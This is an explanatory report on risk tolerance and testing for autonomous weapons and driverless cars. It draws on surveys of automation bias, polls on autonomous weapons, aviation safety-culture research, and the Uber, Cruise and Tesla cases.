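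They complained that China lacked common standards for testing intelligent weapons, that trials were expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that no army could try a weapon in every situation it might face. Training data was another weakness, because China lacks recent combat data and its exercises are less intense than real fighting. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy added that some military data still existed only on paper. The proposed remedies included standard data sets for testing AI-enabled missiles and dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment.

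These complaints are mainly about capacity, and poor tests can lead even cautious leaders to field weapons on weak evidence. Leaders who share the experts' doubts would also expect faults to be more likely, which is a reason to wait. Neither point shows how much harm those leaders would accept.

Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence the PLA. They are not commanders, many have no access to secret programmes, and those who do could not write about them. Censorship may have removed the harshest criticism, but engineers who want money for test ranges have a reason to call the existing ones inadequate. The search terms also favoured articles about nuclear strategy, so the study cannot show how common fear of escalation is among Chinese experts in general.

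Despite their doubts, the authors generally favoured developing the weapons, which they saw as China's best chance of winning a future war. Their articles are good evidence that some people in China's defence establishment care whether military AI works, but much weaker evidence that the PLA will wait until it works before fielding it.

### Trust in algorithms in nine countries

Psychologists distinguish two mistakes with automated advice. Automation bias is when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made this mistake. Algorithm aversion is when people reject a machine's output when they should believe it. The crew of the Vincennes arguably did this with Aegis's altitude readings.

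Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both tendencies among 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples represented all adults in seven of the countries but only urban adults in Russia and China. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Participants practised telling their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They did this five times and learned after each attempt whether they were right.
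2. They then identified ten more aircraft, with only 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.
3. After most answers, they received advice from either a human analyst or an AI program. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing".
4. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

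In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With an AI adviser, the chance of switching was 20 percent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. However, switching is an imperfect measure of overtrust because it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

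Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still being tested, made participants only 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch. The description made hardly any difference among people who distrusted AI in general. If operators behaved similarly, a warning that a system was unverified would do little to stop them relying on it.

Horowitz and Kahn adjusted their results for country but did not report how the countries differed. Their main models, which include country among other variables, appear to explain at most 2 percent of the variation in switching, so country alone cannot explain more than that. This rules out very large differences between these publics but not moderate ones, because single yes-or-no decisions are very noisy. With an average switching rate of 23 percent, national rates could typically lie about 6 points above or below the average and still be within the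 2 percent limit.

### American cadets and officers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) provides some evidence for Horowitz's claim that militaries are unusually careful. In May 2025, the researchers gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country study who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

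Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages are of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

Cadets also paid more attention to testing than the young civilians did. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6 percent when it had not. The civilians switched at almost the same rate with extensive testing (11.7 percent) as without it (11.4 percent). The paper's text and tables give different overall switching rates, but cadets switched less often than civilians in both.

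Military training is only one possible explanation. The cadets were all studying at West Point in the United States, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, and the cadets in 2025. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets but 43 percent of the civilians. The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, which is hardly better than guessing. People who can see the right answer have less reason to accept a wrong one. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores and sex, but it cannot separate the effect of military training from the effects of nationality or the year of the study.

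Kahn and colleagues found no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets, who rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, and civilians, who rejected it in 45.1 percent. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests that these figures include many in which the AI merely confirmed a correct first answer. Keeping that answer is not a rejection of advice, so the figures probably overstate aversion in both groups.

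Cadets have not yet commanded anyone, but Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied more senior officers, who were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent judges several imaginary systems whose features vary at random. This variation lets the researcher separate the effect of one feature, such as the kind of oversight, from the effects of the others. He found that officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

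*Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reports that similar factors influenced officers' trust in AI-enhanced weapons: a machine's technical specifications, its expected effectiveness and the regulations governing it. Overall, the officers doubted the merits of working alongside such machines in a war against a power nearly as strong as the United States. According to the version published by the Modern War Institute, the survey produced more than 800 judgments, but these came from fewer than 100 officers, who were not a representative sample. Each officer gave several answers, so the judgments are weaker evidence about the officer corps than the same number from different officers would be.

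In these results, American officers appear attentive to evidence and oversight, which contrasts with the strategy their civilian leaders adopted in January 2026. The studies did not include Chinese, Russian, Israeli, Indian or European officers, so they cannot show whether American officers are more cautious than others. Lushenko's method would suit that comparison well, because researchers could look for the error rate at which officers in each country stop approving the same weapon.

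### Public opinion on autonomous weapons

More international comparisons cover the public than cover officers. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) covers 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Ipsos described weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention and asked how people felt about their use in war. On average, 61 percent were opposed, 21 percent were in favour and the rest were unsure. Human Rights Watch (2021), which co-founded the campaign that commissioned the poll, gives slightly different figures, with 62 percent opposed among nearly 19,000 people.

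Opposition was highest in Sweden, at 76 percent, followed by Turkey at 73 percent and Hungary at 70 percent. India was the only country where a majority, 56 percent, supported the weapons. The samples from India, China, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were more urban, educated or affluent than those countries' populations as a whole. Turkey and India shared this bias but gave nearly opposite answers, so it does not shift opinion in one predictable direction.

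An earlier poll, from 2018, also doesn't support a simple contrast between democracies and autocracies. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans both to support the weapons (32 percent compared with 24 percent) and to oppose them (60 percent compared with 52 percent), because fewer Chinese were undecided. Which country looks more permissive therefore depends on whether a researcher compares support or opposition.

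Opponents could give several reasons in the 2020 poll. Two-thirds said that machines should not be allowed to kill, while 42 percent of opponents (about a quarter of everyone surveyed) worried about technical failures. The other opponents did not cite poor reliability, so better testing might not change their minds. The poll therefore probably did not mainly measure tolerance of technical risk.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) got more permissive answers by asking about particular uses. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States in January 2026. Respondents rated six uses of military AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from planning evacuation routes to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without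 human intervention.

The automatic defence system was the least popular use in every country, but only the British gave it an average rating (3.89) below 4, the middle of the scale. The wording probably raised its ratings, since the item describes a defensive system that attacks enemy units, whereas the Ipsos polls asked about autonomous weapons in war generally. Horowitz made the related point on Duck of Minerva that someone may reject an autonomous weapon because it is a weapon and not because it is autonomous.

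Support for military AI was higher in China and Taiwan than in the other places surveyed. China is an autocracy and Taiwan is a democracy that fears a Chinese attack, so a shared threat fits this result at least as well as regime type. The study did not include Russia. Ipsos surveyed Russians in 2020, but its *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) did not include them. Recent surveys are therefore of little use for comparing Russia with Ukraine.

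### How opinion responds to error rates and enemies

Polls show what people say when they have been told little about a weapon's performance. In experiments, researchers give randomly assigned groups different information about the same weapon, so any difference between the groups' answers comes from that information.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes toward autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people believed these weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. Some of the moral opposition in polls may therefore be less fixed than it sounds, because people who say that machines should never kill may partly be assuming that machines kill the wrong people more often.

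In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended this research to the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what participants learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, but the type of enemy had no significant effect. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three.

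A warning about targeting errors changed Chinese opinion about as much as opinion elsewhere. This is one of the most useful findings for comparing risk tolerance, because the warning should have had less effect in China if the public there cared less about mistakes. Baseline support was higher in China, but this could have other causes, such as greater enthusiasm for AI, more confidence in the army, or reluctance to criticise a government priority in a survey.

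People also become more willing to accept autonomous weapons when they see a need for them. Horowitz found this in his own experiment, which he discussed on Duck of Minerva. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a Gallup poll of Americans. In the poll, 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinion became more favourable when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already working on them. This suggests that they saw a greater need for the weapons, not that they had become more tolerant of accidents.

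In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use, though the researchers had expected them to oppose it. The same explanation may apply here, as some respondents may have reasoned that if AI is dangerous, their own army had better have it too. The researchers also suggest that people who rate AI as risky may consider it important, and their survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

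### Each side's view of its rival

If believing that a rival has a weapon increases support for building one, each side's beliefs about the other matter. Bresnick found that most of the Chinese experts he studied thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while American officials and industry leaders worried about falling behind China. The two sides cannot both be behind overall, though each could be behind in some areas.

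This mutual fear is worrying because, in the race models, a hostile state that is only slightly behind has the strongest reason to cut corners. Two states could both have that reason if each underestimated its own position. But the models also predict that a state far behind will hold back, and authors from Tsinghua University described military AI in China as "still in its infancy". Fear of being behind could therefore lead a state either to rush or to wait, depending on how large it thinks the gap is.

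None of the studies described here asked people how thoroughly they think a rival tests its weapons. Asking who is ahead doesn't show this, because an American officer might think China is ahead either because its engineers are better or because its army skips tests. Only the second belief would make American testing look like a disadvantage. A survey could ask American and Chinese officers about each other's testing, then compare their answers with what each side's officers say about their own. If both sides underestimated the other's testing, better information might reduce the pressure to hurry.

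### Differences between and within countries

The 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of how much nationality matters. Only 4.8 percent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. The variance between countries was 0.079, which implies a total variance of about 1.65 and standard deviations of about 0.28 points for national averages and 1.25 points for individuals within a country.

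If the answers follow a bell curve, two people from the same country differ by about 1.4 points on average on the seven-point scale, while two national averages differ by about 0.3. If one country is a standard deviation more supportive than the average country and another is a standard deviation less supportive, a random person from the first would be more supportive than a random person from the second only about 62 percent of the time. If the two countries did not differ, the figure would be 50 percent.

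Individual attitudes, age, sex and education accounted for about half of the variance between countries. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkishness, a general willingness to use military force. Countries thus differed partly because these attitudes were more common in some than in others. The exact figures deserve some caution because statistical checks suggested that respondents in different countries used the combined six-item scale slightly differently.

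Nationality also explains little of the disagreement in the Ipsos polls, although the differences between countries look much larger there. In twelve of the countries in the 2018 poll, opposition ranged from 37 percent in India to 65 percent in Peru, but differences between those twelve account for only about 3 percent of the variation in whether individuals opposed the weapons. The rest is variation among people in the same country.

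Differences between countries can matter politically even when they explain little of the variation between individuals. If 45 percent of voters in one country and 55 percent in another support a weapon, nationality explains only 1 percent of the variation in individual support, but referendums in the two countries could have opposite results. However, a few ministers and officers usually make the decision to field a weapon. If their views vary as much as the public's, replacing one defence minister with another from the same country could easily change policy more than the typical difference between two countries would.

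### From attitudes to fielding decisions

Public attitudes are a poor guide to which states have autonomous weapons. The next table compares six states' 2018 Ipsos results with the number of autonomous systems in use that each state had made, according to SIPRI's 2017 list.

| State | Public support | Public opposition | Autonomous systems with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 37% | 0 |
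| Israel | 41% | 41% | 8 |
| China | 32% | 60% | 1 |
| United States | 24% | 52% | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 21% | 54% | 2 |
| Italy | 20% | 58% | 3 |

The Indian public was the most supportive, but India had made none of the weapons, although it had bought Harpy from Israel. Israel fits the idea that public support encourages fielding, but fielding may instead have encouraged support, since Israelis had lived with automatic defences for years before the poll. Turkey is a clearer exception than India, because nearly three-quarters of the Turks in the 2020 poll opposed autonomous weapons, and the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had appeared in Libya several months earlier. Few of them would have known about the drone's appearance there, because the UN report that made it famous came out the following year.

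Officers are closer to the decision, but their attitudes do not determine it either. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warns that officers may approve weapons they do not trust, which he regards as a serious problem. It can be, for example if they approve a weapon because their superiors expect them to, but approval can also be consistent with distrust. Suppose an officer believes that the drone in the earlier threshold example has a one-in-two chance of a serious fault. She should insist on a test in peacetime, when the threshold is 0.10, but could reasonably send the drone to the front untested in war, when it is 0.775. If asked in a survey whether she trusted the drone, she would say no in both cases.

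## Safety-culture surveys in aviation, nuclear power and other industries

Whether a faulty weapon reaches the troops depends partly on officers' attitudes, but also on whether engineers report bad test results and whether their managers listen. Many dangerous industries measure these habits with safety-culture surveys, which ask staff how their organisation behaves. The idea spread after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which international nuclear experts blamed partly on a poor safety culture. *Learning Curve* (Kirwan, Reader and colleagues, 2019) describes how European air-traffic managers borrowed it from the nuclear industry after fatal accidents in 2001 and 2002.

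Safety culture is an organisation's lasting values and habits around safety. Questionnaires mostly measure safety climate, which is how staff see those values and habits when surveyed. Researchers often compare culture to a person's character and climate to their mood.

### Questions, scores and agreement

Reader, Noort and colleagues (2015), in *Safety sans frontières*, used 19 statements to survey the staff of European air-traffic services. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements included:

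- "My manager takes action on the safety issues we raise"
- "People who raise safety issues are seen as troublemakers"
- "We have sufficient staff to do our work safely"

Agreement with the troublemaker statement is a bad sign, so researchers reverse its score by subtracting the answer from 6. They then average each person's scores on each topic, and average those results across everyone in the organisation.

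An overall score mixes several factors that a study of risk tolerance needs to separate. The statement about staffing mainly concerns capacity, and the one about troublemakers concerns openness. The one about managers comes closest to measuring risk tolerance, but a manager might also ignore a warning because of an urgent need. A low score therefore doesn't show that an organisation's leaders are willing to accept more harm.

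An average also means little if the people in a unit disagree. Suppose five members of one squadron answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and five members of another answer 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Both squadrons average 4, but only the first has a shared view. A common test compares the variance of the answers with the variance that random answers would produce, which is 2 on a five-point scale:

agreement = 1 − (observed variance / 2).

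The first squadron has a variance of 0.5 and an agreement score of 0.75, just above the usual minimum of 0.70. The second has a variance of 3, so its score is below zero, which researchers would treat as no agreement.

Bored respondents can also produce high agreement, because a group in which everyone clicks "agree" without reading would easily pass the agreement test. The US Navy began giving its aircrew a 61-question safety survey in 2000 and made it compulsory in 2004. *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys* (O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues, 2011) examined 110,014 completed questionnaires. Eight percent of them had the same rating for all 52 questions in the main analysis, and more than half had the same rating for at least 40. About half of the respondents whom the Navy timed finished within ten minutes, and they were especially likely to repeat one answer.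 Repetition also became more common after the survey became compulsory.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in answers lies between groups:

intraclass correlation = variance between groups / total variance.

It is 0 if every group has the same average, and 1 if everyone within a group gives the same answer but the groups differ.

Suppose that in a survey of many organisations in many countries, differences between countries account for 5 percent of the variance, close to the 4.8 percent that Jungherr and colleagues found for public support of military AI. Differences between organisations within the same country account for 15 percent, and differences between individuals within the same organisation account for the other 80 percent. The intraclass correlation is then 0.05 for countries. For organisations it is 0.20, the sum of the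 country and organisation shares, because two colleagues share both a country and an employer.

Given these figures, one nation could be more cautious than another on average, but that difference would predict little about a particular organisation. If a researcher picked two countries at random and then one organisation from each, the organisation from the more cautious country would be the more cautious one only two times in three, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

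A survey of only one organisation per country would overstate national differences. Countries would appear to account for 20 percent of the variance, but 15 of those 20 percentage points would come from differences between organisations. Averaging six organisations in each country would reduce that contribution from 15 to 2.5 percentage points, and countries would then account for two-thirds of the variation between the national averages.

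### Air-traffic staff in Europe

Reader and colleagues faced this problem because each European country in their study had its own air-traffic provider. They surveyed 17 providers between 2011 and 2013, and the average response rate was 61 percent. The main analysis covered 5,176 operational staff, such as controllers, and 1,230 managers. The next table gives their average scores for incident reporting, which measure how far staff believed they could report problems and get a fair response.

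| Region | Operational staff | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.08 | 4.17 |
| Western Europe | 3.23 | 3.42 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.00 | 3.37 |
| Southern Europe | 2.26 | 3.55 |

Region accounted for roughly 7 to 23 percent of the variation in answers, depending on the topic. Those differences are large for a survey of this kind, but they include differences between providers as well as between countries. Southern Europe is an extreme case. One provider supplied 1,258 of the region's 1,916 operational respondents, so the region's low average may largely reflect that provider's staff.

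The choice of respondents also matters. Managers' answers alone would have ranked Southern Europe second, but operational staff's answers ranked it clearly last. *Safety culture and power* (Tear and Reader, 2018) studied 13,573 employees of 21 providers and found that managers generally had a more favourable view than front-line staff. The gap was wider in countries with high "power distance", where people accept large inequalities of power. Officials who asked only senior officers about a weapons programme could therefore get an especially flattering answer in a hierarchical country.

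The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede developed national-culture scores that include power distance and uncertainty avoidance. Uncertainty avoidance measures how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. Reader and colleagues found that staff in countries with high uncertainty avoidance gave lower safety-culture scores. The correlations ranged from −0.27 to −0.40, and the strongest was for incident reporting. *The relationship between national culture and safety culture* (Noort, Reader and colleagues, 2016) again found a negative link, among 13,616 employees in 21 countries.

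Noort and colleagues suggest that people who dislike uncertainty rely heavily on set procedures, worry about reporting incidents and are less open to other points of view. If so, a country could be very reluctant to adopt an unfamiliar machine and still be bad at discovering its faults. Uncertainty avoidance is therefore a poor proxy for risk tolerance.

### Airline pilots

In the 1990s the psychologists Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt surveyed airline pilots in many countries with the Flight Management Attitudes Questionnaire. Pilots everywhere had much in common, including great pride in their work, but their attitudes to rules, questioning a captain and automation differed by country. Their survey is stronger evidence of national differences than a survey of the general public, because airline pilots do similar work in similar aircraft under international rules.

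*Assessing professional cultural differences between airline pilots and air traffic controllers* notes that national traits remain detectable in pilots despite their common training. It adds that researchers don't know whether these traits resist change or pilot training is too weak to alter them. The answer would matter for weapons crews because, if stronger training could remove the differences, whether they persisted would depend on what an air force chose to teach.

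The influence of nationality also varies by occupation. *Divergent perceptions of safety culture between occupational groups* (2016) found that, among air-traffic staff, national power distance did not affect the answers of engineers and technicians. A national average based on controllers could therefore misrepresent engineers, who are often the first to know that a system is unreliable.

### Problems with national scores and translated questions

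Hofstede based his original scores on questionnaires that IBM employees answered around 1970. One company's staff are a narrow sample of a nation, and countries have changed a lot since then. Reader and colleagues accept that the scores simplify complex cultures and may not describe the air-traffic staff in their sample.

The analysis included 6,407 people, but everyone in a country shared the same Hofstede score, so there were only 17 national cases. Northern Europe had both the best safety-culture scores and the lowest average on all five Hofstede traits in the study, so anything else that sets the region apart, such as staffing or regulation, could produce the same pattern.

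A relationship that holds across countries may not hold across individuals. *Examining the Relationship between Mindfulness, Personality, and National Culture for Construction Safety* describes research in which construction workers in Pakistan who were more averse to uncertainty tended to be more aware of safety, the opposite of the air-traffic result. It is also unclear what uncertainty avoidance implies for fielding new technology. *How Knowledge Worker Teams Deal Effectively with Task Uncertainty* reports that some researchers have linked it to less innovation and others have found no connection, while Hofstede and his co-authors thought that countries high in it were better at turning ideas into products.

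Answers in different languages may not be comparable either. Translators can check a questionnaire by translating it back into the original language, as Reader's team did, but this won't show whether "strongly agree" sounds more forceful in one language than in another. If it does, the two versions might measure changes equally well, but comparing their scores would be a mistake, as it would be with two thermometers if one always read two degrees too high.

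Reader and colleagues found that their survey questions related to the underlying topics in much the same way across regions and jobs. The model fitted far worse when they assumed that the groups also had the same starting points. They interpreted the worse fit as a possible sign of real differences among operational staff. It could also mean that people in different groups chose different numbers to express the same opinion of their employer, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

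Fear can distort answers even more. *Assessment of workplace safety climate among power sector employees* compared multinational and local companies in Pakistan. Employees of the local companies gave higher ratings to management than to their fellow workers. The researchers attributed this to fear of retaliation, although the survey was anonymous. A military that punishes criticism could get excellent scores for the same reason. Direct observation would help expose this. *Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals* found that staff perceptions sometimes did not match the safety practices researchers observed.

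Noort and colleagues propose adjusting safety-culture scores for each country's uncertainty avoidance. The adjustment would make comparisons fairer if national culture affected only how people fill in questionnaires, but they argue that it also affects how people manage safety. If they are right, the adjustment would help an organisation find similar organisations abroad to learn from, but it would hide part of the difference that a study of national risk-taking is meant to measure.

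Accident records avoid some of these problems. Reader and colleagues cite a construction project on which Danish workers lost time to injuries at four times the rate of Swedish workers. Researchers who studied the project attributed the gap partly to differences in legislation, job stability, training and attitudes. A regional average would have hidden this gap, because Denmark and Sweden are both in Northern Europe, the region with the best air-traffic scores.

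### Differences between organisations in one country

The best-known comparison of organisations is between US Navy aircrew and hospital staff. Gaba, Singer and colleagues (2003), in *Differences in Safety Climate between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators*, put 23 similar questions to people from 226 squadrons and 15 hospitals. They counted "problematic" answers, meaning those that suggested the absence of a safety climate:

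| Group | Problematic answers |
|---|---|
| Naval aviators | 5.6% |
| Hospital staff | 17.5% |
| Staff in high-hazard hospital departments | 20.9% |

The share of problematic answers in a survey is often more useful than the average, because one ignored warning can be enough to cause an accident. In the trade article *Measuring safety culture*, an expert says that leaders of highly reliable organisations start to worry when about 10 percent of answers are problematic.

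The hospital rate was three times the naval rate, which fits high-reliability theory. But nurses and pilots do very different work, and the Navy selects its aviators carefully, so the comparison doesn't show that military organisations in general have strong safety habits. Careless answering may also have made the squadrons look better, although the Navy's survey was not yet compulsory.

A Norwegian study compared military and civilian crews who do more similar work. In November 2018 the frigate Helge Ingstad collided with an oil tanker, and the navy lost the ship. The navy's internal investigators suspected that overconfidence and weak safety management were problems across the service. Kongsvik and Aalberg (2022) checked this in *Exploring Organizational Safety Vulnerabilities on Naval Ships*, using a survey that 337 naval and 7,435 civilian crew members had answered two months after the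 accident.

Kongsvik and Aalberg found few differences between naval and civilian crews. Naval crews were slightly less likely to say that they would stop dangerous work, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.61 for civilians. They were also less confident in their colleagues' competence, although the investigators had been concerned about overconfidence. Kongsvik and Aalberg warn against judging a whole navy by one accident, but they acknowledge that their questionnaire may have missed real differences. The collision may also have shaken naval crews' confidence shortly before they answered.

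Safety culture can depend more on people's profession than on their employer. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation* (O'Connor, O'Dea and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 23 studies. One, of 1,308 Australian pilots, found no significant differences among those who flew scheduled services, charter flights and jobs such as crop-spraying. Another found that aircraft mechanics at four European companies shared a strong professional culture, fairly independent of their employers. Two armies whose test engineers had similar training might therefore resemble each other more than their governments do.

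### Whether surveys predict accidents

A survey is useful for predicting accidents only if organisations with worse scores later have more accidents. In the same review, O'Connor and colleagues found that four of the 23 aviation studies tried to compare survey results with safety performance. Only one found evidence that the two were related, and it compared survey results from three companies at a Spanish airport with experts' opinions of their safety rather than with accident records. The review also cites work from other industries that links better safety practices to fewer injuries, including a comparative study of offshore oil installations.

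Accidents can change how people answer safety surveys, so it matters which came first. Desai, Roberts and Ciavarelli (2006), in *The relationship between safety climate and recent accidents*, examined surveys from more than 6,000 members of US Navy squadrons. Squadrons that had recently had minor or moderately severe accidents gave higher scores, while major accidents had no clear effect. Commanders may have spent more on safety after an accident, or crews may have persuaded themselves that the accident was not the squadron's fault. A researcher who compared past accidents with current scores could wrongly conclude that a good safety climate causes accidents.

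O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues' *An Assessment of the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Mishap Risk* (2011) reports the largest test in which the surveys came before the accidents. To avoid careless answers, the researchers used only the 23,442 questionnaires that took more than ten minutes to complete, and only 12 of the 61 questions. They divided each squadron's history into periods of up to nine months and found that a serious accident followed the surveys in 70 of the 531 periods.

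Three questions weakly predicted accidents, one of them in an unexpected direction. Accidents followed in 23 percent of periods when aircrew agreed most strongly that persistent rule-breakers would damage their own careers, compared with 10 percent of the others. Fighter squadrons have more accidents and were overrepresented in the first group, but the difference also appeared among fighter squadrons alone. The researchers suggest that blame and punishment do little to improve safety. Strict discipline could also be a response to a squadron's existing problems.

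Their statistical model partly separated risky squadrons from safer ones. An accident followed in 34 percent of the periods it rated in the most dangerous tenth and in 4 percent of those in the safest tenth. But the model also used the type of aircraft, which predicts accidents without any survey, and the researchers tested the model on the same periods they had used to build it. They concluded that safety climate and accidents are only weakly related.

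Pooled evidence is consistent with a weak link between safety climate and accidents. O'Connor and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) by the psychologist Sharon Clarke, who found a dependable link only in studies that counted accidents after the survey. Studies of accidents before the survey showed no link, which Clarke attributed to the effect of accidents on people's answers.

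Even a moderate correlation between safety climate and later accident rates would be a weak basis for predicting a particular organisation's accident rate. If a better climate went with lower accident rates at a correlation of 0.3, climate would account for 9 percent of the variation in those rates. In a random pair of organisations, the one with the better climate would have the lower accident rate about 60 percent of the time. Surveys may predict behaviour better than they predict rare accidents. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, found links between climate scores and actual behaviour, but considered the path from climate through behaviour to accidents less clear than researchers commonly assume.

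The type of work can affect accident rates more than a good safety climate does. US naval aviators answered safety-climate surveys far more favourably than hospital staff, but naval aviation had 1.5 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours from 2000 to 2009, compared with 0.2 for US commercial aviation. Unlike commercial pilots, naval aviators landed on ships and trained for combat.

### Organisations that operate autonomous systems

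None of these surveys covered organisations that field autonomous weapons or driverless cars. American investigators criticised Uber's safety culture after a fatal crash in 2018, but an inquiry into one company cannot show how that company compares with others.

The survey method would transfer to autonomous systems more easily than the scores. Reader's team wrote their questionnaire after interviewing air-traffic staff and studying past incidents, because general questions often work poorly in a new setting. A survey about autonomous systems would likewise need its own questions, such as whether engineers could report a failed test without harming their careers, or whether managers had ever postponed a release because of one. Researchers should ask testers, operators and managers the same questions, since differences between their answers could be more revealing than the average.

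Finding enough organisations would be harder. In the earlier example, a researcher needed six in each country before the national averages reflected mainly national differences. Few states have six comparable units that use the same kind of autonomous weapon, so a survey might compare units or companies well and still reveal little about nations. Comparing companies is more practical. O'Connor and colleagues note that rival offshore oil and gas firms have worked together to improve their safety climate, and they recommend that airlines pool their survey data with records of safety performance.

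Publishing survey results could make the answers less honest. Reader and colleagues did not name the 17 countries in their study because they feared that public pressure would lead providers to hide problems or encourage staff to give favourable answers. A drone maker whose contracts depended on its safety-culture score would have the same incentive.

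## Driverless cars and AI companies

Several American companies have tested or run driverless cars on public roads under the same federal regulator. One of them publishes how many miles its cars have driven, so researchers can calculate its crashes per mile. They can seldom calculate a comparable rate for weapons. The companies differ sharply in how they have treated test evidence and the officials who asked for it.

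### Uber and Cruise

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Bloomberg's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) reports that the car's sensors detected her about six seconds before impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic driving and relied on the operator to brake.

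The operator was looking at her phone, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's managers had accepted a known hazard to make the ride smoother, with no emergency to justify it, which is fairly good evidence of high risk tolerance.

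The NTSB also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight. Uber had moved test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. This fits the claim that companies take less care where no outsider checks, although the car was in trials rather than commercial service.

Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, was already carrying passengers when one of its cars injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A hit-and-run driver had knocked her into the car's path. After the Cruise car hit her, its software made it pull forward, dragging her 20 feet, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

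The next day Cruise staff briefed officials. Cruise later hired a law firm, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise, the lawyers found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers did not find proof of intent to deceive in those briefings, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that GM, Cruise's parent company, was also the law firm's client, and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The report therefore can't show whether GM was pressing Cruise to expand.

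The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had admitted giving a false record to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deal to avoid prosecution (Claims Journal, 2024). California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

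### Tesla

Tesla sells unfinished driving software to ordinary drivers and improves it while they use it. About 2.4 million of its cars have Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes but needs a driver ready to take over.

In 2021 Tesla began to rely on cameras alone instead of cameras and radar. Cameras work poorly in glare, fog and dust, so the company added software to detect when their view was degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact.

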